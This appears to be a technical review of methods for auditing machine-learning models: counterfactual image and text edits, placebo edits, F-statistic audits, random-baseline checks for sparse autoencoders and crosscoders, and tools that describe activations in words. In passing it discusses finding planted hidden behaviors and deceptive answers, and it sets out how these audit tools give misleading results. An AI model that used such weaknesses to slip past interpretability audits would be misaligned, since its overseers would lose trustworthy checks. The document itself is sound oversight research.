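The generator made two versions of each image, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The researchers compared these versions with each other rather than with the original. If the generator smooths the skin in every image it makes, for example, the smoothing appears in both versions and so doesn't show up as a difference between them. The researchers also changed the training method so that the generator would alter only what affected the classifier's output.

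Two dermatologists reviewed the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They first chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then listed the differences. For all five classifiers, the most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, a sign dermatologists also use. Other differences, such as hair or a pink tint on the surrounding skin, had little to do with the lesion. In the close-ups, hair usually appeared in the benign version.

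DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint without a learned tool by shifting the color of 20,260 real images with a fixed formula and recording each classifier's response. Pinker images produced more benign scores from one classifier and more malignant scores from another, as the generated pairs had suggested. This is good evidence that the tint affects the classifiers' scores, but it covers only one attribute. DeGrave and colleagues note that no existing technique could reliably add or remove most of the other attributes one at a time.

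The same check shows that how often a change appears is not a reliable measure of how strongly it affects a classifier. Dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, in 42% of pairs, but another classifier, DeepDerm, responded most to the color shift. How often a change appears depends partly on which changes the generator can make easily and which ones the reviewers notice.

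Reviewers can also disagree with the obvious reading of an edit. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) had a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists review edits from a generator called StylEx. One edit to photographs of eyes thickened the eyeliner and raised both the predicted chance of low hemoglobin and the predicted chance that the patient was female. Low hemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier had learned to use makeup as a sign of sex.

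Lang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say that their method was not designed to establish causes. They trained StylEx on the classifier's own training images, so both models could have learned the same links between makeup and other features. They also found edits that the experts could see but not explain. *TACE* (2024) reports another problem, that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ itself in medical images.

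### An audit with a deliberately faulty generator

In most of these audits, nobody knows the true leak, but Sarkar built in a known one as part of a broader method for finding which scene features cause a vision model to fail. The method varies the generator's controls on a fixed schedule, records the target's error on each image, and computes an F-statistic for each control.

To compute an F-statistic, the auditor groups the errors by the setting of one control, such as drawing style:

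F = (variation between the groups' averages) / (variation within the groups).

The F-statistic is the variation between groups divided by the variation within groups, each calculated as a sum of squared differences divided by its degrees of freedom. Suppose three images in one style have errors of 1, 2 and 3, and three in another have errors of 3, 4 and 5. The group averages are 2 and 4, and the overall average is 3. The variation between groups is (3 × 1² + 3 × 1²) / 1 = 6, and the variation within groups is 4 / 4 = 1, so F = 6. If style made no difference, F would usually be near 1. If style has a real effect, F grows with the number of images, so auditors should compare F-statistics only between tests of the same design and size.

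Testing only some of the possible combinations of settings takes fewer images. For five controls with two settings each, Sarkar suggests eight images instead of the 32 a full test would need. With eight, however, the effect of one control can't be separated from the joint effect of some pair of others. Sixteen well-chosen images avoid this problem.

Sarkar first tried the method with a clean generator and targets with planted faults. One target classified shapes after training on images in which shape always went with horizontal position and only a few orientations appeared. The audit gave F = 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position, both statistically significant. But size scored 5.8, although Sarkar had planted no fault involving size. Small shapes may be harder to classify, but an auditor who ranked the controls by F would have put size ahead of horizontal position, the planted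 shortcut.

A second target, which labeled the objects in rendered scenes, relied heavily on background complexity. Sarkar retrained it to respond the same way to pairs of scenes that differed only in an unwanted feature. The F-statistic for background complexity fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but the one for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. After a repair, an auditor should therefore repeat the whole audit, including the controls that looked harmless.

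The third experiment used the toy generator whose drawing style also changed an object's size. The "rough" style made objects 30% larger and the "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. The F-statistic for style was higher than with a clean generator because changing the style also changed the size. The F-statistic for size was lower because an object drawn at the "small" setting could be larger than intended, so the setting was a less reliable indicator of the size the target saw.

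The auditor can recognize this as a fault only by comparing the results with those from the clean generator. A clean generator paired with a target that really relied on style could produce the same two statistics, which is the kind of ambiguity the impossibility theorem describes. Sarkar correctly says that the method detects entanglement without labels for it, but the method had a perfect generator as a reference.

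Even with a reference, the pattern of changes does not reliably locate the leak. The F-statistic for shape fell from 8.7 to 4.6, although the fault did not involve shape. This drop was almost as large as the 4.7 rise for style. Measuring the drawn objects would have revealed the fault more directly, without using the target.

Auditors rarely have a clean generator for realistic images, and if they had one, they would use it for the audit instead of a learned one. A 3D renderer may provide a partial reference for properties such as lighting and camera angle. Sarkar's tests used only simple programmed generators, not the diffusion models that produce realistic pictures, and could examine only properties that the generator had a control for.

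### Rewriting text twice

Language models can make counterfactual texts from an instruction such as "make this answer more positive, but change nothing else", but they rarely change only what was asked. The model writes a new text from beginning to end rather than editing the original, and it is trained toward clean, well-formatted prose. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected typos in nearly every rewrite, whatever attribute it was supposed to change.

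The researchers' targets were *reward models*, which score a language model's responses and whose scores developers use in training. In one test, they checked whether starting a film review with a vowel changed a reward model's score, which it should not. They added typos to some reviews that started with a vowel, including one that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and this version scored −5.6. Someone who simply compared the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

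Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the first rewrite to restore the vowel. The second rewrite also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos.

The algebra is similar to that for images. Let τ be the attribute's effect on the score. Let e₀ be the contribution of everything else the rewriter might change in the original, and let e₁ and e₂ be the same contribution after one and two rewrites. For a text that has the attribute at the start:

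original − first rewrite = τ + e₀ − e₁

second rewrite − first rewrite = τ + e₂ − e₁

If e₁ and e₂ have the same average, they cancel when the auditor averages over many texts, leaving τ. For texts that originally lack the attribute, the auditor subtracts the second rewrite from the first. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) had used a related comparison for images in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. They compared each edited face with the generator's own copy of the original, because copying alone changes a face.

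In the vowel test, Reber and colleagues put typos in a growing share of the words. The simple comparison of the original reviews and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the target and varied how often positive reviews were long. The true effect of length should have been about zero whatever the mix of reviews. The single rewrite did much better here than in the vowel test, but its estimate still drifted as the correlation between length and sentiment increased. The double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

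The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. When Reber and colleagues applied it to leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than in simple comparisons. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly a measurement artifact.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unrequested changes must come from the same distribution whichever way it changes the attribute. Second, those changes must have an additive effect on the score that doesn't depend on the attribute or on anything the rewriter leaves unchanged.

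The first assumption fails when an unrequested change reverses along with the requested one. In one of their own samples, the original text listed what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" provide, and the first rewrite, which was meant to make the tone negative, changed this to "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive tone. The double-rewrite estimate for this text is 0.070, but the two rewrites differ in meaning as well as tone, and a third or fourth rewrite would not separate these differences.

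The assumption also fails if each rewrite polishes the text a little more. Suppose every pass adds p points. The estimate is then τ + p for texts that began with the attribute and τ − p for texts that began without it. These errors cancel if the two groups are equally large, but an error of 0.6p remains if 80% of the texts began with the attribute. An auditor can check for this by reporting the two groups separately, although a real effect may also differ between them.

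The second assumption fails if, for example, the reward model penalizes typos more in cheerful reviews than in gloomy ones. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the estimate would then apply to clean text but might not hold for the messier text that people write.

Some attributes don't apply to a text. In Reber and colleagues' data, one response asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. After two rewrites for sentiment, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers read samples to catch such cases and kept only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout. An auditor who edits a single prompt to confirm a hypothesis can read both versions in full, but in a large audit someone has to read a random sample.

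### The checks in order

**Off-target change.** The auditor can test for this first because the test does not require the target. The auditor applies each edit to a few hundred inputs and measures every attribute that might matter, before and after. The results form a table of unintended changes, or leaks, with a row for each edit and a column for each attribute. The measuring tool should not share training labels with the generator. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided labeling their faces with a classifier for this reason, since its biases would have entered the edits. If a leak is large, the auditor can improve the edit or correct for the leak with a regression. Even a small leak can matter if the target responds strongly to the leaked attribute.

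**Use placebo edits.** These are changes that should not affect the result, so the target's response to them shows how much change the procedure produces by itself. For text, the auditor can request a paraphrase or change something trivial, such as the first letter. For images, the auditor can copy the picture through the generator without an edit, or flip it. Dash and colleagues used two such edits when they audited a classifier that labels faces as attractive:

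| Edit | Labels that changed | Net shift toward "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the image | 7.3% | −0.9 points |
| Brighten the image | 19.2% | −0.1 points |
| Add bangs | 10.6% | +0.5 points |
| Make the hair black | 10.3% | +1.8 points |
| Make the hair black and the skin pale | 18.0% | +15.8 points |

The net shift is the percentage of faces whose label changed to "attractive" minus the percentage whose label changed from it. Brightening changed more labels than the pale-skin edit, but equally in both directions, while the pale-skin changes went mostly one way. The number of changed labels alone would therefore have been misleading. Black hair alone had little net effect, which suggests that skin tone accounts for most of the net shift in the last row. Brightening is an imperfect placebo here because it also makes skin look lighter.

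**People should rate the edits.** Raters should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which attribute the auditor meant to change. They should rate a fixed list of attributes and also answer an open question about what else differs, because a fixed list can omit things, as it did with the earrings. Specialized inputs need at least two expert raters, so that the auditor can see how often they agree.

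**Repeating with a second generator.** Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, show that a generator does not need to be trained on the same data as the target. Their edits also changed attributes other than the intended one. They consider this a strength because it keeps the images realistic, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to measure the effect of one attribute alone.

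Two generators trained on similar photographs may have the same leak, in which case their results will agree however large the artifact is. A second generator is most useful when its leak differs from the first's and the auditor has measured both. In the makeup example, the first generator had a leak of 0.5 and gave an effect of 0.04. Suppose a second has a leak of 0.2 and gives 0.022. The results differ by 0.018 and the leaks by 0.3, so the effect of hair length is 0.018 / 0.3 = 0.06. Hair length therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 to the first result, and makeup accounts for the remaining 0.01.

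## Testing feature dictionaries against random baselines

Nobody can tell by looking at an activation whether a feature dictionary has divided it correctly, so auditors use indirect scores, such as how well the dictionary rebuilds activations or how accurately a language model can describe its entries. Several recent papers computed these scores for dictionaries with random parts, or for dictionaries trained on random networks, and the scores often stayed high.

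### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list z of entry strengths, most of them zero:

z = f(W x + b)

W and b are learned weights and offsets, and f is a function that sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, one for each entry, plus a constant c:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

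Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the active entries' strengths, weighted by λ. The dictionary size m is usually much larger than the number of values in the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 entries for activations of 2,304 numbers in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

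The penalty affects which features the dictionary can find. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength a, and the dictionary assigns it strength z. Training minimizes (a − z)² + λz, so the best z is a − λ/2. The dictionary therefore understates the feature, and it misses any feature weaker than λ/2. Suppose instead that two perpendicular features always occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate entries incur a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favors the merged entry even if the target uses the two features separately.

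Many newer dictionaries replace the penalty with a limit. A TopK dictionary keeps the k strongest entries for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some activations get more entries than others, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Raising the limit can make entries less consistent. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often an entry that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rarely active entries in TopK dictionaries, the rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. At k = 128, many entries near the cutoff were almost tied, so a small change in wording could push one out. An auditor might mistake this for a change in what the target computed.

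Dictionary size made little difference in that experiment, but a larger dictionary may replace one general entry with several specific ones, so size partly determines how finely an audit describes the target. An auditing game with a planted behavior showed that the text used to train the dictionary matters too.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They gave every dictionary 3,200 entries and an average of 20 active ones to match the data. They compared each feature with the closest entry by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

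When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four architectures, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which arranges its entries in a hierarchy), explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had an entry with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 features. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well from directions that don't match the features.

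In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four architectures then explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. This is a problem for auditors looking for hidden behaviors, which may well be rare.

TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its stricter limit on active features, which leaves training less room to find alternatives. This fits the identifiability results, in which stronger assumptions rule out more of the competing descriptions. The assumption didn't have to be exactly true, since the number of active features varied around 20 and TopK always allowed at most 20. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark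 with correlated features, where its average similarity to the true features was 0.64 with k = 20, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

On real activations, partly random versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simplified setup, but this test could not establish that, because nobody knows the true features of a real model and the researchers could compare only scores. Scores that barely separate trained dictionaries from partly random ones might also fail to reflect a real advantage.

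### Dictionaries with random parts

For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each dictionary. The *frozen decoder* had fixed random directions, and training determined only when to use them. The *frozen encoder* had random activation patterns, and training adjusted the directions and thresholds. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

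The researchers used several scores besides explained variance. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe an entry from the passages that activated it most, and another use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. For sparse probing, they looked for single entries that predicted a known concept, such as sentiment. For causal editing, they changed entries so that the target's output would, for example, place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

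The best handicapped version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionary. On probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on editing 0.73 and 0.72. However, these near-matches come from different versions, as the results for BatchTopK on the model Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
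| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

No handicapped version matched the trained dictionaries on every measure. In 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, with three seeds for each version, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance every time. They did significantly better on probing in 21 comparisons and on editing in 20. Training helps, but by much less than one would infer from the trained dictionaries' scores alone.

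The soft-frozen decoder was also not fully random. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This freedom explains only part of the result. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the similarity to a real feature to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

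Some of these scores are high for reasons unrelated to learning. Probing selects the best of tens of thousands of entries, and a few will track sentiment by chance. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and probed at chance level, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing probably scores about 0.5.

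### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the target rather than the tool in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or word fragments) before the first layer. In a further control, they replaced the embeddings with new random noise at every position, so a token had different numbers each time it appeared.

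A language model described 100 entries from each dictionary. It then used each description to judge whether tokens in a set of passages had been marked correctly. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models.

A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so a dictionary entry can respond to one word and get an accurate description. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each entry's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the entries there were more abstract. In the random networks, most entries kept responding to only one or a few tokens, so their descriptions were accurate but largely reflected the input text.

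### What survives a new seed

If a dictionary has found the target's own features, training it again from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched entries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a pair as shared if both methods matched it with a similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries. Smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42%, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of entries appeared in only one dictionary.

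Many of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description therefore does not show that another run would find the same entry.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This rate is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule used only the decoder directions. About 52% of entries reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Removing some of the stable entries damaged reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

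The unstable entries occupied much the same region of activation space in different runs but divided it along different axes, so they were not pure noise. In a simulation, entries for 20 features confined to a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while entries for 80 unconfined features almost always reappeared. As with the rotated pigment and size controls, an auditor can report that the target uses such a region but should not rely on axis names from a single run.

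More training makes dictionary entries more stable, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has been trained enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, but only 2% of entries strictly matched, rising to 29% after 50 million.

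Stability scores need a baseline too, because large random dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes training runs in which reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

The results of interventions can also depend on the random seed. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries for an astronomy model. All of them beat a random direction of equal length on a test of causal effect. But changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a test with one seed could have made the dictionaries look much better or worse than they were.

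### Do the results discredit the features or the scores?

Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that dictionaries find nothing in trained networks beyond what they find in random ones. The best evidence that dictionaries do find more in trained networks comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who repeated their seed test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries collapsed, although the descriptions of entries could still score highly. Dictionaries therefore do respond to something that training put into the network, but the usual interpretability score can fail to reflect it.

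The reply does not cover the test with 3,200 known features, which measured recovery directly. That test used artificial data, so its percentages may not apply to real models, but it shows that a dictionary with the right size and sparsity can still miss most features. The reply is also of limited use to an auditor with a particular finding, because even though some entries probably correspond to features of the target, a high score does not show that the entry behind the finding does.

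### Features that look new after fine-tuning

Auditors often want to know what fine-tuning added to a model. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each entry j has one strength f_j for a given text and two directions, d_base and d_chat. If d_base has shrunk to zero, the entry seems to represent something that only the chat model has.

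Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can produce such entries by itself. For each entry, the penalty is proportional to

f_j (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and λ is 0.4. Training reduces each strength by 0.2, according to the earlier formula. The chat direction keeps a length of 0.8 and the base direction drops to zero. The feature then looks unique to the chat model, even though the base model has it too. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

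The other problem, *latent decoupling*, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared feature with two entries, one for each model. Two entries incur the same penalty as a single shared one, so the penalty doesn't push training to combine them. The researchers found such pairs with identical directions.

Their diagnostic, *latent scaling*, measures how much of the supposedly new feature the base model contains. The auditor finds the multiple β of the entry's chat contribution, f_j d_chat, that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both models have it.

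To find the cause, the auditor repeats the calculation separately on the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. If the feature appears in the base model's error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the base model's reconstruction, other entries are representing it, which indicates decoupling. In the example, the base error contains 0.15 of the feature and the chat error 0.2, a ratio of 0.75. Minder and colleagues accepted an entry as chat-specific only if this ratio was below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

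The L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 entries that looked unique to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. When the crosscoder was trained with BatchTopK instead, most of its chat-only entries passed. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction. It also limits how many entries can be active across a batch, and splitting a shared feature uses two of them instead of one, so training discourages splitting.

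The researchers also tested the effects of selected entries by adding their chat contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. They then measured how far the output still was from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the entries that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of this gap near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, latent scaling identified the important entries, but the apparent difference between the models did not.

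Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models. Even with every entry included, each crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, so the dictionaries left out much of what fine-tuned behavior depends on. The method also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

Retraining with a different seed would not have exposed the artifact, because independently trained L1 crosscoders showed similar effects. Choosing a tool for stability alone would also favor the L1 penalty, which caused the false findings, because it makes entries in ordinary dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of entries were unstable in an L1 dictionary, compared with 9.8% in a TopK dictionary with a similar number of active entries, although the L1 dictionary explained less variance.

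### Choosing a null model and reading the result

Heap and colleagues' random networks and Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries are both null models, but they answer different questions:

| | Random target | Random tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor replaces | The target's weights | Part or all of the dictionary |
| What stays the same | The text, the training method and the scoring | The target's activations, the text and the scoring |
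| Question | Does the result depend on what the target learned? | Does the result depend on what the dictionary learned? |
| Meaning of an equally high score | The text, the architecture or the scoring can explain the result | The dictionary's training adds no evidence, though the activations may still contain the information |

Suppose a dictionary entry separates honest answers from deceptive ones. If a dictionary trained on a random target does this equally well, the wording of the answers is probably enough to explain the result. If only a random dictionary matches it, the target's activations may differ between the two groups. The auditor can report that difference, but has no evidence that the entry is one of the target's own features.

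The auditor can randomize all of the target's weights to test whether the result depends on training at all, or keep the embeddings and randomize only the later layers to test whether those layers add anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the embeddings of a Pythia model alone predicted the location of named places with an R² of about 0.45, and after random layers the R² was still about 0.38. The trained layers' contribution is their improvement over the random layers, which was small in this case. Randomly rotating the activations is a useful null for claims about single neurons, but a weak one for a sparse autoencoder, because the dictionary can rotate with the activations and leave the loss unchanged.

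To test a particular finding, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the score before looking at the results, such as how accurately one entry separates the two groups of answers.
2. Build B null versions, using the same text and settings as the original.
3. Repeat the whole search on each one and record its best entry. Comparing the original's best entry with an arbitrary null entry would ignore the advantage of having searched through thousands.
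4. Count the null versions that score at least as high as the original. If there are n, the p-value is (1 + n)/(B + 1).
5. Report the difference in scores along with the p-value.

Twenty null versions are enough to give a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each dictionary, so 20 of that size would take about 240 GPU-hours. Shuffling the labels of the answers takes much less compute because it reuses the same dictionary and activations, but it tests only whether the search could have found the association by chance.

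The size of the difference matters because very different results can have the same p-value. Suppose the original entry separates the answers with 84% accuracy. The best entry from each of 20 random targets reaches 62% to 66%, and the best from each of 20 random dictionaries reaches 80% to 83%. Both comparisons give a p-value of 0.048. The target's training accounts for at least 18 points of the accuracy, but training the dictionary added as little as one.

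## Testing tools that describe activations in words

With a feature dictionary, the auditor has to work out what each entry means. A verbalizer saves that step by writing the description itself, but its errors are harder to trace because the same correct sentence can come from the target, the input text or information already in the verbalizer.

### How the three kinds work

The simplest kind needs no training. The auditor runs the target on a text and copies the activation at one token. The auditor then gives a copy of the same model a prompt such as "The country of origin for x" and replaces the activation at x with the copied one. The model completes the phrase as if x were whatever the activation represents. Li and colleagues tested a version called Patchscopes. They inserted each activation at each of Llama 3's 32 layers in turn and counted a result as correct if the right answer appeared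 in any of the 32 completions.

An activation oracle learns to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave theirs a prompt with one placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they added the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

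The scaling makes the added part as long as h, so the oracle can accept activations from any layer. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the target had received, yes-or-no classifications of a text, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Token prediction needs no labels, so it can supply unlimited training data, but it also trains the oracle to recover nearby text. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 GPU-hours.

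In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes short summaries of text snippets. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
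2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of a new activation. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and the squared error gives each description a score.
3. Training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first step, and adjusts the reconstructor to the new descriptions. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

Developers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained,

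FVE = 1 − (average of ‖a − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²),

where a is an activation, ā is the average activation and AR(z) is the reconstruction from description z. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first step alone usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The first step gives the tool a prior from another model. The prompt asked Claude which four or five features a language model would use to predict the next text, and what such a model "must be thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The bold headings that persisted through training come from this step. But the step is hard to omit, because some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

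The reconstructor might also have learned to read a code hidden in the wording. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary meaning of the words, although the descriptions can still be false.

### When the text alone is enough

Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target received a passage that mentioned the country or athlete, and the verbalizer had to name the currency or sport from the target's activations. For the text-only baseline, the same model received the passage and the question but no activations. The trained verbalizer was an early form of activation oracle, trained only on questions about conversations.

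| | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither verbalizer beat the baseline on average, so a high score on this benchmark does not show that a tool has read anything beyond the text.

The researchers tested whether text inversion could explain the verbalizer's score by giving an ordinary Llama 3 the question and the passage rebuilt from the activations. Its average accuracy was also 0.64. When they rebuilt the passage from a single activation, the text had the right general structure but often lacked the key words, so text inversion is a greater concern when a tool receives activations from every token.

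Equal scores do not prove that the verbalizer worked by text inversion. The trained verbalizer did better than the text-only baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on the origins of foods (0.45 against 0.58), so the two did not always give the same answers. The scoring also affected the comparison, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the baseline tended to give longer replies. An auditor should require both to answer in the same format.

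### Facts that only the target knows

A better test uses facts that are in neither the input nor the tool's training data. Li and colleagues made up 72 people, wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each, and trained target models on these texts. They used three versions of the data. In the test, the input was only "My name is" followed by the person's name.

In the first, the facts fit the names. Mohammad Aziz, for instance, came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. An auditor could easily attribute the difference to knowledge read from the target.

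The second version shuffled the facts, so that Aziz came from France. The verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, but 94% of its answers matched the original countries. The verbalizer had reported facts it could guess from the names instead of the ones the target had learned.

The third version used invented names and facts. Both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes. The target had learned much of this material, since it could complete sentences about these people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. The verbalizers may have scored zero because the activations for "My name is" did not contain the facts, or because the verbalizers could not produce words they had never seen.

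To remove the vocabulary problem, Li and colleagues also trained the verbalizer on invented biographies. As in the Gravos Brixuna example, it then answered about equally well whether or not the target had learned them. There were 200 people, 160 of them in the verbalizer's training, and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The averages over the six attributes show the same pattern for Patchscopes:

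| | Target trained on the biographies | Target not trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Linear classifier on the target's activations | 0.25 | not tested |

The first column covers the 40 people left out of the verbalizer's training. With only 240 answers, its sampling error is about three percentage points, so the small differences between the columns mean little.

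Guessing could account for much of these scores. A random guess among ten equally common answers is right 10% of the time, but if a quarter of the people share one favorite food, always naming that food is right 25% of the time. The right comparison is therefore the score from always giving the most common answer. For the same reason, the linear classifier's score of 0.25 is weak evidence that the activations contained the facts at all.

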